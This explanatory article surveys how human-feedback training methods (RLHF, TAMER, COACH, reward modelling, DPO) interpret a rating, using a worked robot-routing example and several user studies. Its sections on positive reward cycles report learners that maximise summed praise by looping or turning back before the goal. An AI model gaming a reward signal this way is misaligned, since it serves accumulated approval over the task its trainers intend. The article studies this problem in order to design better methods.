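# What a Human Rating Is Assumed to Mean Across Alignment Methods

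## Background: what a method must assume about a rating

Many AI systems learn part of their behaviour from human judgements. A person, the rater, watches a system act or reads what it has written, then scores, praises or corrects it, or picks the better of two attempts. A training method uses those judgements to change the behaviour of the system, the learner. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to fine-tune language models. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RLHF has made those models significantly more helpful, truthful and controllable. Other methods train robots and game-playing programs, often with only a praise button and a blame button.

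Suppose a robot heading for a door reaches a three-way fork and steps into the middle branch, and its trainer presses "good". The trainer may have liked that single step, or may have thought it was nothing special but that the robot was now headed for a decent result. Perhaps the robot has been taking a longer route all morning and the trainer is pleased with the improvement. The press could also mean that the middle branch is the right one, or that it is better than another branch the trainer had in mind. The robot receives the same signal in every case.

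The designer of the training method therefore has to decide what a button press means. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues observe in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) that designers typically equate the feedback with one quantity from reinforcement learning, and that each choice of quantity leads to a different kind of method. An earlier survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), lists interpreting the feedback correctly among the main challenges of the approach, because the interpretation determines how a rating changes the learner's behaviour.

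### The quantities a rating could report

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of decisions. At each moment the learner is in a state s, which includes everything relevant to the next decision (for the robot, where it stands). It takes an action a and moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward r(s, a) is a number that scores that step. In a video game, the points can serve as rewards. For many other tasks nobody has defined a reward, so ratings have to replace it or help the learner infer it.

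The learner's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. The return is the sum of rewards from some point until the task ends:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. All steps count equally when γ = 1, while γ = 0 makes the return equal to the reward because only the present step counts.

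The short route reaches the door in 3 steps, the middle route in 5 and the long route in 9, counting the step at the fork. The reward is −1 for every step, and γ is 1. The robot cannot turn back or change branches, so its only decision is at the fork.

The value V^π(s) is the return that a learner can expect from state s if it follows policy π from there on. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a first and follows π afterwards:

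Q^π(s, a) = E[r(s, a) + γV^π(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and E stands for the average over chance. At the fork the action values are −3, −5 and −9. They hold for every policy, since no decisions remain once the robot has entered a branch. (With γ = 0.9 they would shrink to about −2.7, −4.1 and −6.1, in the same order.)

The advantage measures an action against what the learner would do on average in that state:

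A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

A step's advantage depends on the learner's policy. A learner that always takes the long route has a value of −9 at the fork, so the middle route's advantage is −5 − (−9) = +4. For a learner that always takes the short route, it is −5 − (−3) = −2. A learner that picks evenly among the three routes has a value of about −5.7, so the middle route's advantage is about +0.7. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho et al., 2017) makes the general argument that, for any three actions of unequal worth, the middle action has a positive advantage when the learner nearly always takes the worst action and a negative one when it nearly always takes the best.

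The optimal advantage, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), removes this dependence on the learner. The star marks quantities under the best possible policy. A best action has an advantage of zero, and every other action has a negative advantage equal in size to the expected return lost by taking it instead of a best action.

| | Short route | Middle route | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of the first step | −1 | −1 | −1 |
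| Action value Q | −3 | −5 | −9 |
| Optimal advantage | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| Advantage, if the learner always goes long | +6 | +4 | 0 |
| Advantage, if the learner always goes short | 0 | −2 | −6 |

Raters often see only a clip of behaviour. A segment is such a clip, a run of states and actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), and its partial return is the sum of the rewards inside it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, set against this a second score, regret, which is the sum of the segment's optimal advantages with the sign reversed. Where chance plays no part, regret also equals

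V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

so it takes in where the segment leaves the learner. Take the single step into the middle route. Its partial return is −1, the same as for a step into the short route. Four steps still remain, though, so its regret is −3 − (−1 − 4) = 2, while the step into the short route has a regret of 0. If the clips run all the way to the door, the disagreement vanishes: the middle route trails the short one by 2 on either score. Knox and colleagues show that this holds whenever two segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance.

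### Why a rating needs a feedback model

A feedback model is a formula for the probability of each rating a person might give, depending on what the person wants. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, build such models from a set of options, a "grounding" that links each option to some behaviour of the robot, and a rule that makes an option more probable the higher the reward of the behaviour linked to it. When a rater compares two clips, the options are the clips, and each is linked to the behaviour it shows. When a rater gives praise or blame, praise is linked to what the robot did and blame to what the rater had expected it to do, so the rating is also a comparison between two behaviours.

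Learning then runs the formula backwards, by Bayes' rule:

P(reward function | rating) ∝ P(rating | reward function) × P(reward function)

The last term is what the learner believed before the rating came in. The term before it is the feedback model, and without it the learner cannot use the rating to update that belief. Many methods rely on a feedback model without stating it explicitly. For example, an engineer who feeds ratings straight into a standard reinforcement learning algorithm has assumed that a rating equals a reward.

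Could a learner pick up the feedback model from the ratings themselves? Not from ratings alone. Praise for the middle route fits a trainer who wants the robot at the door soon and praises progress. It fits just as well a trainer who wants the robot to dawdle and presses "good" whenever it fails to. More presses of the same kind cannot separate the two, because every one of them fits both stories. Something has to come from outside the data, if only the assumption that people tend to praise what they like. Knox and colleagues make a related point about the usual training procedure for comparisons. It searches for the reward function that minimises

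loss = −Σ log P(the choice the rater made | reward function)

and they call this loss "under-specified" until somebody defines P.

Researchers give different meanings to the same human act. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recounts that when a person corrects a robot's path, Jain and colleagues treat the corrected path as a demonstration of the task. Jeon, Milli and Dragan propose treating it as the winner of a comparison with the original path. Treating the correction as a demonstration extracts more information from it, because this assumes that the new path is close to the best possible, not just better than the original.

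### The logistic choice rule

For the probability itself, most of this literature uses one curve. The logistic choice rule puts the chance that a rater picks option A over option B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[score(A) − score(B)]))

The chance that the rater picks A is one half when the scores are equal and rises towards 1 along an S-curve as A's lead grows. β sets how closely the rater follows the scores. At β = 0 the rater picks at random, and at very large β the rater almost always picks the option with the higher score. With β = 1, a lead of 2 gives 88%, 4 gives 98% and 6 gives 99.8%. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β, so many papers leave β out, and the examples below keep it at 1.

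The rule is much older than machine learning. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to a 1928 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on chess. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and it now carries their names. Bradley came to it from taste tests. Flavour has no natural measuring scale and tasters tire, as Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, explains, so an experimenter does better to offer a few samples at a time. In the original form each item has a positive worth w, and

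P(i over j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

Taking the logarithm of worth as the score turns this into the logistic formula.

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the same rule from an assumption about choice in general. His choice axiom holds that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Formally, if T is the full set of options and S a smaller set inside it, then

P_S(i) = P_T(i) / Σ P_T(k), summed over every k in S

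Each option therefore has a fixed worth, proportional to the chance that a person picks it from the full set. The chance that a person picks it from a smaller set is its worth divided by the total worth of the options in that set. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. At the fork, a rater who scores whole routes by their return would choose the short one 87.9% of the time, the middle one 11.9% and the long one 0.2%. The odds of short against middle are about 7.4 to 1, and they stay the same if the long route is closed.

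Other S-shaped curves would also work. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed one based on the normal distribution in 1927, and Bradley reports that it and the logistic curve give very similar results in applications. Jeon and colleagues add another justification for the logistic rule, which is that it makes the fewest assumptions, in the maximum-entropy sense, about a person whose choices fall short of the best by a given average amount. The rule is still in common use. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops.

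The shape of the curve, then, is a fairly safe assumption. The score that goes into it is a much bigger one, and the rule leaves it open. For a food sample this hardly matters, because a taster asked which sample is nicer has little else to report. A step in a corridor has a reward, an action value and an advantage, and they differ. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, make the gap explicit by writing the rule with a placeholder, g:

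P(segment 1 over segment 2) = logistic(Σg over segment 1 − Σg over segment 2)

where logistic(x) is short for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Put the reward in for g and the formula compares partial returns. Put the optimal advantage in and it compares regrets. The same pile of comparisons can train either version.

The learner can draw very different conclusions from the same comparisons, depending on what it takes g to be. Suppose it starts with even odds on two hypotheses: the rater wants the robot at the door quickly (a reward of −1 per step), or the rater does not care how long it takes (0 per step). The rater watches two one-step clips from the fork and prefers the step into the short route to the step into the middle one. If g is reward, both hypotheses give that choice a 50% chance, so the learner's belief in the first stays at 50%. If g is optimal advantage, the first hypothesis gives it an 88%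 chance and the second 50%, so belief in the first rises to 64%. After five independent choices like this, that belief is 94% if g is optimal advantage and still 50% if g is reward.

When several people rate, the usual formula also assumes that they all share one preference mechanism, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. An old example in Bradley shows how this assumption can fail. Two judges each compared pork roasts from hogs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. The first diet was one judge's least-chosen, picked in 1 of its 10 comparisons, and the other judge's favourite, picked in 7 of 10. The pooled data showed no clear difference between the diets.

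### Five readings of the middle route

With these definitions, one can turn the possible meanings of the trainer's press into predictions and check them. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) gives formulas for three of these meanings. If the rating is a reward, it equals r(s, a). If it is an advantage, it equals A^π(s, a) for the learner's current policy. COACH, a method for training robots by live feedback, uses the rating this way. If the rating corrects the policy, it is 1 when the action matches the one the trainer has in mind and 0 otherwise.

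According to Zhang and colleagues, TAMER, an earlier method for live feedback, uses the return reading, in which a rating roughly equals the action value under the policy the trainer wants. Taken literally, both the reward and return readings imply a negative rating even for the short route, so a method that uses either has to allow for raters who place zero elsewhere on the scale.

Surveys sometimes classify the same method differently. Zhang and colleagues place Advise, which collects "right" and "wrong" labels, under reward, while *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* places it under direct policy labels. The second classification fits better because Advise's formula counts how many more "right" than "wrong" labels an action has received. EXPAND, the system in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020), expresses the same idea in terms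 of advantage, taking praise to mean that the action's advantage is zero, whatever the learner currently does. Inverse reinforcement learning also treats human input as showing the right action, but it infers a reward function from demonstrations instead of using ratings.

Reward modelling and direct preference optimization (DPO) both rely on comparisons. Reward modelling trains a network to predict a score from people's choices, while DPO uses those choices to adjust the policy without a separate reward model. If a rating is a comparison, the middle route has no rating by itself, only a probability of being chosen over a named alternative. A single press of "good" can also be treated as a comparison, through the link that Jeon, Milli and Dragan draw between blame and expectation. If whole routes are scored by return, a trainer who expected the long route praises the middle one 98% of the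 time, and a trainer who expected the short route praises it 12% of the time.

| Reading | What the rating reports | Prediction for the middle route | Methods that assume it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | The score of the single step | −1, the same as for the other two routes | Standard reinforcement learning run directly on ratings |
| Return | Everything from this step to the door | −5 | TAMER |
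| Advantage | The gain over the learner's current behaviour | +4 if the learner always goes long, −2 if it always goes short | COACH |
| Policy correction | Whether this is the right action | "Wrong": 0 on a scale of 0 or 1, with an optimal advantage of −2 | Advise, EXPAND; inverse reinforcement learning, from demonstrations |
| Comparison | Which of two options scores higher | Beats the short route 12% of the time over whole routes; over first steps, 50% by partial return and 12% by regret | Reward modelling, DPO |

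## Ratings read as reward or as long-run worth

The most direct way to use a rating is to treat it as a numerical reward. "Good" adds 1, "bad" subtracts 1, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest total. Standard reinforcement learning already maximises such a total, so this needs no new algorithm. Several early systems that learned from people worked this way.

### Adding up the ratings

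*Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes a software agent of that name in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world whose users chat in shared rooms. The agent had nine actions it could take unprompted, such as proposing a topic, introducing two users to each other or staying silent. Users could reward or punish it at any time with a typed command. Verbs they already used playfully, such as "hug" and "spank", also counted but carried less weight. The program treated each rating like any other reward, crediting it to Cobot's latest action and passing some of the credit back to earlier ones.

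In five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and 254 users gave it 3,171 ratings, about one for every twenty actions. It learned to suit the users who had clear preferences, but its average reward, the standard measure of success in reinforcement learning, fell. Isbell and colleagues explain that users grew bored with things they had once liked, and that satisfied users tended to stop rating. A running total counts silence as zero, so it does not distinguish a contented user who has stopped rating from an indifferent one.

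People also tend to give more praise than blame. In an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 18 people trained a learner on a simulated cooking task. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, report that 16 of the 18 gave more praise than blame in the first quarter of the session, when the learner was generally at its worst. Over whole sessions, 69.8% of the ratings were positive. Knox and Stone found the same tendency in their own data from 46 people who had trained learners to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car out of a valley. Of these, 45 gave more praise than blame in total, and one gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose learners could not clear ten lines a game gave more praise than blame.

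Constant praise misleads a learner that adds up its ratings. If the trainer presses "good" at every step, the short route earns 3, the middle route 5 and the long route 9, so the robot learns to take the long route. More generally, suppose each step should be rated −1, but the trainer is generous and rates every step c points too high. A route of n steps then earns n(c − 1). The short route still earns the most if c is below 1, all three routes tie if c is exactly 1, and the order reverses if c is above 1.

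A negative rating for a wrong turn may be too weak to correct this. Suppose the trainer gives −1 for entering the wrong branch, then +1 again for each step towards the door. The middle route earns −1 + 4 = 3, the same as the short one, and the long route earns −1 + 8 = 7. The short route would beat the long one only if the rating for entering the long route were below −5.

A big reward at the door makes no difference when γ = 1, since every route includes it. With γ = 0.9, it can make the short route worth more than an endless run of +1 ratings, but only if the rating for the last step exceeds 1/(1 − γ) = 10, the value of that endless run. With γ = 0.99, the rating has to exceed 100.

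The robot in this example cannot turn back, so it can never collect more than nine presses on the way. Where a learner can retrace its steps, it can go on collecting. A positive reward cycle is a series of actions that brings the learner back to the state it started from with a net gain:

f(s₀, a₀) + γf(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿf(sₙ, aₙ) > 0

where f is the rating. If going round pays more than finishing, a learner that maximises its total will never finish. Researchers knew of the problem from the late 1990s, from hints that programmers add to a reward function to speed up learning. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, traced it to the human habit of praising and called it the "positive circuits" problem.

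### Incentive or message

Researchers can also use positive reward cycles to test what people mean by a rating. A parent who gives a toddler a sticker for using the toilet may intend it as an incentive, expecting the child to think that this is a good way to get stickers, or as a message, expecting the child to conclude that using the toilet must be right. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested these two accounts against each other in two experiments. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, reported the same two experiments and added five more.

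They defined a learner for each account. The reward-maximising learner picks the action with the highest rating plus the best discounted sum of ratings it can collect afterwards. The action-signalling learner tries to infer which policy the rater has in mind:

P(target policy | ratings) ∝ P(target policy) × Π P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, target policy)

Here Π is the product over all the ratings so far. In the interactive experiments, the last term was an S-curve in the rating f, which ranged from −1 to 1. It equalled 1 / (1 + exp(−2f)) if the action was right under that policy and 1 / (1 + exp(2f)) if it was wrong. The strongest praise is then about 7.4 times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one. No response is equally likely after either, so the learner gets no information from it.

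The two learners end up behaving the same way when the task is a single choice, such as pressing one lever once, so Ho and colleagues used a task with several steps. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid and has to reach the house in the top right corner. It should follow the path up the left side and along the top (up, up, right, right) and stay out of the garden, which covers the other four tiles.

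The loop up, up, right, down, down, left has four good moves and two bad ones. The last move counts as good because it takes the dog out of the garden. If a rater praises good moves and blames bad ones in equal measure, the loop yields a positive total reward, and a reward-maximising dog will walk it for ever. A rater who thinks of ratings as incentives should avoid this, either by saving praise for arrival or by punishing the bad moves hard enough. Ho and colleagues prove that when a cycle yields more reward than the behaviour the rater wants, fixed ratings cannot teach that behaviour to a reward-maximising learner, because such a learner settles on whatever yields the most reward.

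In the first experiment, 39 people each watched 24 clips, one for every possible move on the lawn. Each clip showed a differently coloured dog, so that no clip seemed to continue another. The raters answered on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). They also judged which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would prefer to nothing. Ho and colleagues used these judgements to check that the raters themselves would see a cycle as a net gain for the dog. Thirty-six of the 39 raters produced at least one such cycle. Ratings for the six-move loop summed to +1.20 on average.

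Ho and colleagues tested whether raters thought of shocks and treats as incentives, and of scolding and praise as communication. They gave 40 people a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another 40 a purely verbal one. Positive cycles appeared in the ratings of 36 people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group.

Isolated clips leave out the history between a rater and a learner. A sensible trainer might praise the early steps only until the dog has learned them, and the cycle would then disappear. So another 37 people trained one dog over eight "days". The dog was scripted to improve regardless of their feedback, perform perfectly on days six and seven, and walk the six-move loop on day eight. Praise for the correct moves along the way had fallen by then but was still well above zero, and the loop still earned +0.67 on average. In a longer version, with 41 people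 and seven perfect days before the loop, its average fell to +0.19, which Ho and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. This result is the most favorable to the incentive account, since it looks like a trainer weaning a dog off treats. But praise for the individual steps never reached zero, and it may also have fallen because people say less about what a learner already does well.

The last three experiments used real learning algorithms. Ho and colleagues divided 540 people among six algorithms, four that maximised reward and two that inferred the target policy. They first confirmed with simulated raters that all six could learn the walk from well-designed incentives, so any failure would come from the ratings. They also told the raters that their bonus depended on how the learner later performed on its own.

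People taught all the learners to stay on the path, but only the action-signalling learners reliably went on into the house. The others turned back near the door to collect more praise. This happened in all three experiments, which used dogs that explored at random a fifth of the time, dogs that never explored, and a virtual four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without crossing a white carpet. The raters did not cut their praise for intermediate steps when a learner exploited it. In the first experiment, they gave slightly more of it to the learners that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it. Ho and colleagues observe that the better an algorithm was at maximising reward, the worse people did at training it.

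This is strong evidence that people do not rate as if the learner will add up their praise, but weaker evidence that they use ratings to mark actions as right or wrong. The ratings in the first experiment fell into two large groups. Fifteen people praised right moves and blamed wrong ones, as the action-signalling account predicts. Another 16 praised any step onto the path, even away from the house, and blamed any step into the garden, which neither account predicts. They may have been trying to teach "stay on the path" first and the rest later. Ho and colleagues had analysed the same data and found only one person whose ratings looked like a set of incentives.

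Every experiment used the same small lawn, and the learners had no preferences of their own, whereas a real dog may find walking tiring. In the three-route example, a robot that loses 1 for each step and gains 1 in praise gets the same total from every route, and one that loses 2 does best on the short route again. So an owner's positive cycles may do less harm to a dog than to a program. Ho and colleagues suggest instead that children and dogs cope with such trainers because they may take the feedback as a message.

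*Punishment* reports the same pattern in four experiments on whether people treat punishment as a loss imposed on the offender or as a communication. People expected a punishment that carried a message but imposed no loss to work as well as one that imposed a loss, and in some situations they preferred it. They readily inferred a punishment's intended message and expected learning to depend on how easy it was to infer. These findings concern people's expectations and don't show how well anyone learns from such punishments. Ho and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people who punished someone for wronging them felt satisfied only if the offender showed that they had understood the message.

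This matters for a method that adds up ratings because the method relies on the size of each one. The robot's trainer needed to give a blame rating below −5 to keep the robot off the long route. Someone who thinks of blame as a message has no reason to go that low, since one clear "no" is enough to convey it.

### TAMER: predicting the rating and choosing greedily

If adding up ratings causes the trouble, a method can avoid it by not adding them up. Knox and Stone (2008) proposed such a method, *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), and tested it on Tetris. The learner cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game, and reached that level about ten times faster than the best programs that learned without a trainer. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), they explain that a learner should need few failed attempts because each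 one costs money in areas such as driving or investment.

People react with a delay, so the first task is to decide which action a rating refers to. TAMER spreads each rating over recent actions in proportion to the chance that each one prompted it. In one experiment with 0.8-second steps, Knox and Stone assumed that a press referred to some moment between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds earlier, all equally likely. Suppose the robot steps into the middle branch and moves on, and the trainer presses "good" 0.25 seconds into the next step. The 0.25-second window of possible moments then covers the last 0.15 seconds of the step at the fork and the first 0.1 seconds of the next one, so the step at the fork gets 0.6 of the rating and the next step gets 0.4. Several quick presses add to the same label, so a trainer can show strong approval by pressing fast.

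The second step is ordinary regression. TAMER fits a function R̂(s, a) that predicts the rating a person would give to action a in state s, and adjusts it slightly with each new label. The function generalizes to similar situations that nobody has rated. Knox and Stone advise giving recent labels more weight because they think a trainer's standards shift during a session.

Then the learner acts. In each state it takes the action with the highest predicted rating:

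a = argmax R̂(s, a)

The meaning of a rating changes in the last step, when the learner chooses an action. A standard learner chooses by the action value Q, which includes expected future reward. TAMER uses the predicted rating in place of Q. It can be described as a learner with γ = 0, which maximizes only the next rating, or as a learner that treats the rating as Q itself. It makes the same choices under either description. Because the learner never looks ahead, it does well only if the trainer rates each action by where it leads.

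A trainer who rates the three first steps by their action values (−3, −5 and −9) but sets zero at −6 would give them +3, +1 and −3, and TAMER would choose the short route. It would choose the same route wherever the trainer put the zero, because adding the same amount to every rating in a state, as a trainer in a generally good mood might, does not change which is highest. The table compares TAMER with a learner that adds up ratings without discounting, for several ways of rating.

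| How the trainer rates | Totals for short, middle, long | Adding up chooses | Greedy choice at the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for every step | −3, −5, −9 | Short | No preference |
| +1 for every step | 3, 5, 9 | Long | No preference |
| −1 for a wrong turn, +1 for every other step | 3, 3, 7 | Long | Short |
| +1 on reaching the door, nothing before | 1, 1, 1 | No preference | No preference |
| Long-run worth of each step, with zero at −6 | 12, 15, 9 | Middle | Short |

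In the last row, each of the trainer's ratings already accounts for future steps, so a learner that adds the ratings up counts those steps twice. The short route collects +3, +4 and +5, while the middle route starts lower but can total more because it has two more steps. The first row shows the opposite mistake, where neither the trainer nor the learner counts the future. The trainer rates each step only by its immediate penalty, which gives TAMER no basis for choosing a route at the fork.

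The third row also shows that TAMER requires less of ratings than the return reading suggests. They only have to put the best action first in each state, which labels of "right" and "wrong" can do as well as action values. TAMER's success is therefore evidence that ratings usually favour the better action, but it doesn't show whether the trainers were judging long-run worth or simple correctness. If trainers praised any step onto the path, forwards or backwards, those actions would still tie, and TAMER couldn't tell which was better. The method also needs the rating for a given action to stay much the same as the learner improves, and MacGlashan and colleagues dispute that it does.

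Other researchers have built on the framework. Knox and Stone list a version by Vien and Ertel for actions that vary continuously, such as a steering angle, and one by Li and colleagues that shows trainers how confident the learner is or how it has performed so far. This information changed how many ratings trainers gave and how well the learner did. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), by Knox and Stone, combines a trainer's ratings with a reward function written in code.

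### How far ahead the learner should look

A range of discount factors lies between TAMER and the plain sum. Programmers who write the reward function rarely set γ below 0.9, but Knox and Stone noticed that designers who used human ratings had nearly all set it lower. Thomaz and Breazeal used 0.75, and Cobot used 0.7, at which a rating five steps ahead keeps only 17% of its weight. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted five milliseconds, so a rating one second away counted for about 13%. Even designers who treated ratings as rewards had thus kept their learners short-sighted, and nobody had explained why this helped.

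To find out, Knox and Stone built VI-TAMER. It predicts ratings as TAMER does, but it treats them as rewards and plans ahead with them by repeating one update for every state:

V(s) ← max over a of [R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′)V(s′)]

T(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a. Setting γ = 0 gives TAMER's greedy rule, and setting γ = 1 gives the undiscounted sum.

Their first test used a different planner and recorded data. They took models of the ratings given by 19 people who had trained TAMER to drive the car out of the valley, and had new learners maximise the predicted ratings at various discount factors (γ). With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. As γ rose, the learners collected more predicted praise and did worse at the task. However, these trainers had rated a short-sighted learner and might have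 rated a far-sighted one differently.

In the second test, people trained VI-TAMER live, teaching a robot to find water in a grid of 30 squares where the shortest path took 19 moves. Knox and Stone kept data from 42 people, split over five discount factors (γ). Success fell as γ rose, with a clear difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.9 and a larger one between 0 and 1. They searched the learned ratings for loops with a net gain and found one in 35 of the 42 cases. Half of the people who gave more blame than praise had still created such a loop.

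Trainers did blame far-sighted learners more. At γ = 0 everyone gave more praise than blame, while at 0.99 and above most gave more blame than praise. One trainer remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work. Ho and colleagues found that people do not adapt, but they looked at ratings for the same correct moves, whereas Knox and Stone compared total praise with total blame. A learner that wanders about gives its trainer more to blame, so the totals can shift even if the trainer does not adapt. Some trainers probably did adapt as well, but the far-sighted learners still did poorly.

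The third test changed only what happened at the goal. In the first two, reaching the goal ended the episode and the praise, so a learner that expected more praise had a reason to avoid the goal. In the third, Knox and Stone returned the robot to the start and let the ratings carry on, which made the task a continuing one. With data from 107 people, success was about equally high at every γ below 1.

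The three routes show why. Suppose the trainer gives +1 for each step and an extra +1 at the door, and the robot returns to the fork each time it arrives. The short route then yields 4 points every 3 steps, or 1.33 per step, compared with 1.2 for the middle route and 1.11 for the long one. A learner that looks far ahead prefers the short route because it reaches the extra point more often. Raising every rating by the same amount raises all three averages equally, so the trainer's generosity no longer distorts the comparison as it did with the plain sum. Without the extra point, all three routes would average 1 per step and tie.

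One could also reverse the bias by counting every rating as negative, so that the learner hurries to the end. Knox and Stone reject this because it works only if every ending is good. In another experiment, they added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal was, so ratings that were always negative would teach a far-sighted learner to jump into it. The planner again did best when the task was continuing.

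### What remains of the literal reading

The one real advantage of reading ratings as rewards is that the learner can find out what the task is for. Suppose the trainer has marked the short route right and the other two wrong, and then someone blocks the short route. A greedy learner can't choose between the remaining routes because their ratings are equally bad. A learner that knows each step has a reward of -1 until it reaches the door can work out that the middle route totals -5 and the long one -9. It might even find a route its trainer had never thought of.

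Knox and Stone tested for this benefit in the learners that had mastered the walk to the water in their continuing task. They started each learner from ten squares off the usual path, and 18 of the 19 trained at γ = 0.99 reached the goal from all ten. When the usual path was blocked near the goal, nine of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. The far-sighted learners may have seen more of the off-path squares during training, which would explain part of the first result. Still, the second result suggests that some of them had learned where the goal was as well as how to get there.

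This worked in a grid small enough for the program to update every square about 40 times per step. In larger tasks, a learner has to concentrate on states near its current one. Squares the robot has visited then look valuable because people have praised it there, while distant squares keep their starting value of zero, so the robot stays near where it started. When Knox and Stone gave the grid task to a planner that concentrated on nearby states, it needed 272 steps on average to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 for the planner that updated every square. They recommend short-sighted learning for practical use and research into far-sighted learning in continuing tasks.

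## Ratings read as a comparison with the learner's current behaviour

TAMER and the methods that add up ratings assume that an action's rating stays the same while the learner changes. If the trainer rates the step into the middle route +1 in the morning, a rating in the afternoon should also be near +1. Under the advantage reading, a rating instead measures how much better the action is than what the learner currently does on average, A^π(s, a), so it changes whenever that average changes. Zhang and colleagues call such ratings policy-dependent and fixed ratings policy-independent.

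Suppose the robot always takes the long route at first and gradually learns to take the short one. If the trainer's ratings are advantages, each route receives the following ratings.

| Share of trips by the short route (the rest by the long one) | None | One third | Two thirds | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating for the short route | +6 | +4 | +2 | 0 |
| Rating for the middle route | +4 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
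| Rating for the long route | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 |

The middle route takes 5 steps in every column and the trainer wants the same thing throughout, yet the trainer praises the route early and criticises it later.

### One step, three histories

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people rate behaviour by comparing it with what the learner currently does. They recruited people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight across the green, an "alright" dog avoided the green but made a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. Before starting, the raters saw examples of all three and read that their own dog was already bad, alright or good from earlier training.

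Each rater watched three trips and, after every step, set a slider that ran from −50 to 50, with labels for a mild electric shock, scolding, praise and treats, and "do nothing" at zero. The ratings did not affect the dog's behaviour. It always made the third trip in the alright way, while its behaviour on the first two depended on the condition. MacGlashan and colleagues then compared the ratings of the first step of the third trip, which was the same for everyone.

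| Condition | First two trips | Mean rating | Median rating | Middle route's advantage after a similar history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | 9.8 | 24 | +4 (robot always went long) |
| Steady | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 0 (robot always took the middle) |
| Degrading | Good | −10.8 | −18 | −2 (robot always went short) |

Ratings differed across the three conditions (Kruskal-Wallis test, p < 0.01). In pairwise tests corrected for multiple comparisons, the improving condition differed from each of the others (p < 0.01 for both), but the steady and degrading conditions did not differ significantly from each other. Ratings were above zero in the improving condition (p < 0.05) and below zero in the steady (p < 0.01) and degrading (p < 0.05) conditions.

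This is good evidence that a learner's past behaviour affects the rating of its next step, but weaker evidence that past behaviour can turn a negative rating into a positive one. The test for the improving condition was one-sided, and a two-sided test would not have been significant at the usual 5% level. The mean in that condition was also far below the median, which suggests that a minority of raters still gave the step a very low rating. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part.

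The advantage reading only partly fits the pattern. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero, yet the steady condition produced the lowest mean rating of the three. A fixed standard fits no better. Measured against the best route, the middle route scores −2 whatever the dog did before, so raters should never praise it. Averaging the two scores gives +1, −1 and −2, which match the signs of the mean ratings but not their order. Perhaps raters judged the step partly against the dog's habits and partly against the best route, which they had all seen. Raters in the steady condition had also watched the dog make the same detour twice despite their ratings, so exasperation may explain part of their mean of −18.3.

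Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. Zhang and colleagues surveyed the field four years later and cited only this paper for policy-dependent ratings.

### Why ratings thin out

Trainers often give many ratings at the start and few later on. *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* describes this as an established finding, and the users who stopped rating Cobot fit the pattern. The advantage reading can explain the decline, because a learner that has improved has less room to improve further. But trainers also get tired, as MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge. Fatigue is less of a concern in their own experiment because raters in every condition had watched two full trips before the step in question and had used the slider after every step. Fatigue would have affected all of them about equally, and it doesn't explain a change of sign.

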